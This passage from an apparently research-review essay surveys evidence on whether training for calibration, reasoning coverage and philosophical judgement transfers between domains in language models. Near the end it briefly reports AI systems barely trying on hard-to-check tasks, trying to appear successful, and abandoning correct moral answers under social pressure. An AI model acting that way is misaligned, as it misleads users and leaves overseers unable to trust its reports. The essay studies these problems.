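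This counts against the Carl plan's third premise, since a system prompt is a crude epistemic constitution and the prompts that did best at forecasting had no advantage in reviewing papers. The evidence isn't strong, though, because the average Brier score ranged only from about 0.215 to 0.235 across prompts, and noise can easily hide differences that small. Prompts may also be too weak a way to change how a model reasons.

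### A reward for covering the considerations

One method in the study did generalise widely. Many open questions have no answer key, but people have written about them, with mixed quality. Training a model to imitate these texts rewards it for their bad judgements as well as their good points, and discourages it from thinking of anything the writers missed. The study's "reasoning coverage" reward uses the texts differently:

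1. List the considerations that the human text raises.
2. Have the model reason about the same question.
3. Give it a reward equal to the share of the listed considerations that it mentions.

Suppose someone wrote about whether to stake a company and raised five considerations: debt, rivals, staff, timing and the owner's health. A model that mentions four of them scores 0.8, even if it reaches the opposite conclusion. Adding a sixth that the writer overlooked doesn't change the score.

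The researchers trained a model on arguments from an online debating forum, old books and highly cited scientific papers. The trained model improved by a large margin on new subjects and under different measures of truth-seeking. It also began to organise its answers like forecasting reports with explicit probabilities, although it was not rewarded for doing so.

The improvement came from much longer reasoning, which the untrained model couldn't use well even when prompted to reason at length. The training seems to have made the model better at thinking of considerations, but not clearly better at weighing them. The reward has the same weakness as a rubric that gives full marks for listing every relevant point without making a recommendation. Still, an adviser that overlooks an important fact, such as a debt, will give poor advice however well it weighs everything else.

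Training on the Brier score alone improved the calibration and discrimination of the model's forecasts. The gains extended a little beyond forecasting, as the model also became less prone to shaping its answers to be acceptable. But training on the coverage reward first and the Brier score second worked poorly, even though the two would seem to be complementary because the Brier score rewards a model for turning considerations into a judgement. The study doesn't explain this result.

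The paper describes itself as "stage-setting" and not conclusive. Its comparison of models with the debate-based judge covered only models from before mid-2024, which were much weaker than today's. Some skills may transfer only once a model is more capable, so the negative results may not hold for newer systems.

### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

The evidence is mixed on whether the skill of knowing how far to trust one's own answer transfers. It should be among the easiest skills to transfer, since it depends less on the subject than most knowledge does. Chandak and colleagues found that training on forecasting questions also improved calibration on popular benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. RLCR also reduced calibration error on unfamiliar datasets, but far less than on the training dataset.

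*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) reports a case in which calibration did not transfer. Training a model on trivia with a reward based on the Brier score reduced its calibration error on trivia from 42% to 16%, but its error on school mathematics problems went from 32% to 33%. A different reward, which used targets derived from entropy (a measure of how spread out a model's answers are), reduced the error to 7% on trivia and 3% on mathematics. So the failure was due to the particular training signal, not to a general inability to transfer calibration between the two subjects. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) observe that recent calibration training methods leave models overconfident when the questions change, and they propose using the model's confidence in its reasoning as an additional signal.

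All these tests have answer keys. If calibration carries over from trivia to mathematics, it is more plausible that it also carries over to judgements about what a company should value, but no one can confirm this the same way because those judgements have no answer key.

### From mathematics to conversation

Most of the recent progress in reasoning has come from training on mathematics and code. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that progress carries over to open-ended requests. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the reward. One reward came from a program that checked the final answer, and the other from a reward model trained on human preferences. An AI judge then compared the trained models' replies to open-ended requests with a reference model's replies.

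| Training | Mathematics problems solved | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Win rate, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Many subjects, checked answers | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics produced 45% of the improvement that training on conversation did on one measure and 71% on the other. That is a lot of transfer, but the starting model had never been trained as an assistant, so part of the gain may just come from learning to reply clearly. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, still did worse than the one trained on conversation, with win rates of only 30.3% and 65.0%. The gap also remained when the researchers discounted long answers and formatting,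 and when they used a different AI judge.

In the other direction, the model trained on conversation solved almost as many mathematics problems as the one trained on mathematics, although its training used no answer key. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may encode some of what makes an answer correct.

"Open-ended" here means that there is no answer key and the judge picks the preferable reply. A reply that encourages the client to stake the company might win such a comparison. The experiment therefore shows that training on checkable questions improves open-ended answers up to a point, but it can't show whether judgement also improves.

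### Judging philosophical arguments

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, come closer to measuring judgement. They accept that nobody can mark a model's answer on whether, say, utilitarianism is true, but argue that people can mark a specific criticism of a specific argument, and that doing so helps us make progress on the larger question.

The dataset contains 951 criticisms on subjects including ethics, decision theory and politics. In one example, somebody claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The human raters gave this criticism an overall score of 0.05 or less out of 1, because the premise only reports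 what someone believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better criticism, which the raters scored at 0.95 or above, locates the hidden "ought" in the second premise, since saying that all her beliefs are true amounts to saying that we ought to do what she thinks we ought to do.

Cooper and colleagues scored each model by how often it ranked two criticisms of the same argument in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs that the human rater had scored far apart. Random guessing had an error of 0.173, and GPT-5 had the lowest error, 0.080. The ranking of models broadly matched their general ability, which favours the idea that competence in philosophy develops with general competence.

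Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference, however. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes were within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't generalise to conceptual questions.

Switching a model's reasoning on or off is a poor test of that guess, because the model has had the same training either way. Comparisons between separately trained versions of a model are more informative. In three of the four such pairs, the reasoning version had a lower error, by 0.001, 0.004 and 0.015. In the fourth, its error was higher by 0.007. These differences are also small, so the guess may well be right for the models of 2025. However, the scores depend heavily on one person's ratings, and Cooper and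 colleagues warn that a model could score well by giving high ratings to long criticisms in the researchers' own style, because nearly all of these are strong.

Research on related skills suggests that training on checkable questions may make existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) examined tests of whether a model can track what other people believe, which a wise adviser needs to do. It concludes that models trained on checkable rewards cope better with variations in the tests, but probably don't reason about them in new ways. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a model trained on coding examples did better on English questions about moral uncertainty than one trained on examples of general helpfulness. In Hindi, the model trained on helpfulness did better, which the paper attributes mainly to how the models handled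 the language.

### Capability and disposition

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects AIs to become able to do philosophy by default, since an AI that is better than people at everything is by definition better at philosophy. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), he says he thinks the main difficulty is getting an AI that can reason in ways people would endorse on reflection to actually do so.

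Carlsmith thinks much of philosophy consists of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, brainwashing is clearly manipulation, and emotional rhetoric may or may not be, but an AI that can predict how a client will react to every possible wording will face cases that no person has considered. It can't always ask the client what counts as manipulation, because the wording of the question may determine the answer.

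Carlsmith also suspects that ethics may have no objectively correct method. In that case, the right way to extend a concept like manipulation would be partly specific to human beings, and teaching it would be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching mathematics. This is a problem for the Carl plan, because there is no reason to expect a contest in physics and forecasting to select a specifically human way of reasoning about ethics. Carlsmith notes that other hard-to-check subjects allow workarounds, such as scoring short-range forecasts when the long-range ones haven't resolved, but ethics never provides such feedback.

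Even so, Carlsmith recommends training on related skills, such as logic, legal analysis, and the calibration and humility that forecasting teaches. This would supplement direct training on excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, preferably by people who had to apply a principle to a new case in practice.

If Carlsmith is right about capability, better prompts or examples should often be enough to bring out good reasoning. Some evidence fits this. Cooper and colleagues found that a few examples made a model reason more thoroughly and avoid some of its mistakes. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) concludes that models match or exceed human experts at identifying morally relevant facts and weighing moral considerations, and that even some smaller models do well with better elicitation. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports the impression that AI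 systems barely try on tasks that are very hard to check. It attributes a related habit, trying to appear successful, mainly to how developers grade such tasks in training.

The coverage experiment suggests the opposite, because prompting couldn't get the untrained model to use long reasoning well. That model lacked the ability, though a stronger one might have it.

Carlsmith grants that people may need AI with good philosophical judgement well before superintelligence arrives. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay worries that AI systems will overtake people in most fields while still being backward or distorted in their philosophy, and that by then it will be too late to stop. The commenter also doubts that human evaluations would stay reliable for a system optimised to do well on them.

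A mild version of this would be an adviser that became better at facts but no steadier about values. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) asked nine models factual and moral questions and then applied misleading social pressure. More capable models were less likely to abandon a correct factual answer. On moral questions, the models abandoned 37% of the answers that the researchers had counted as correct, and capability made no difference. The models had initially answered the moral questions at about the level of chance, so some of those answers may have been guesses. But even when the models had been highly confident, they abandoned 41% of their moral answers, compared with 19% of their factual ones.
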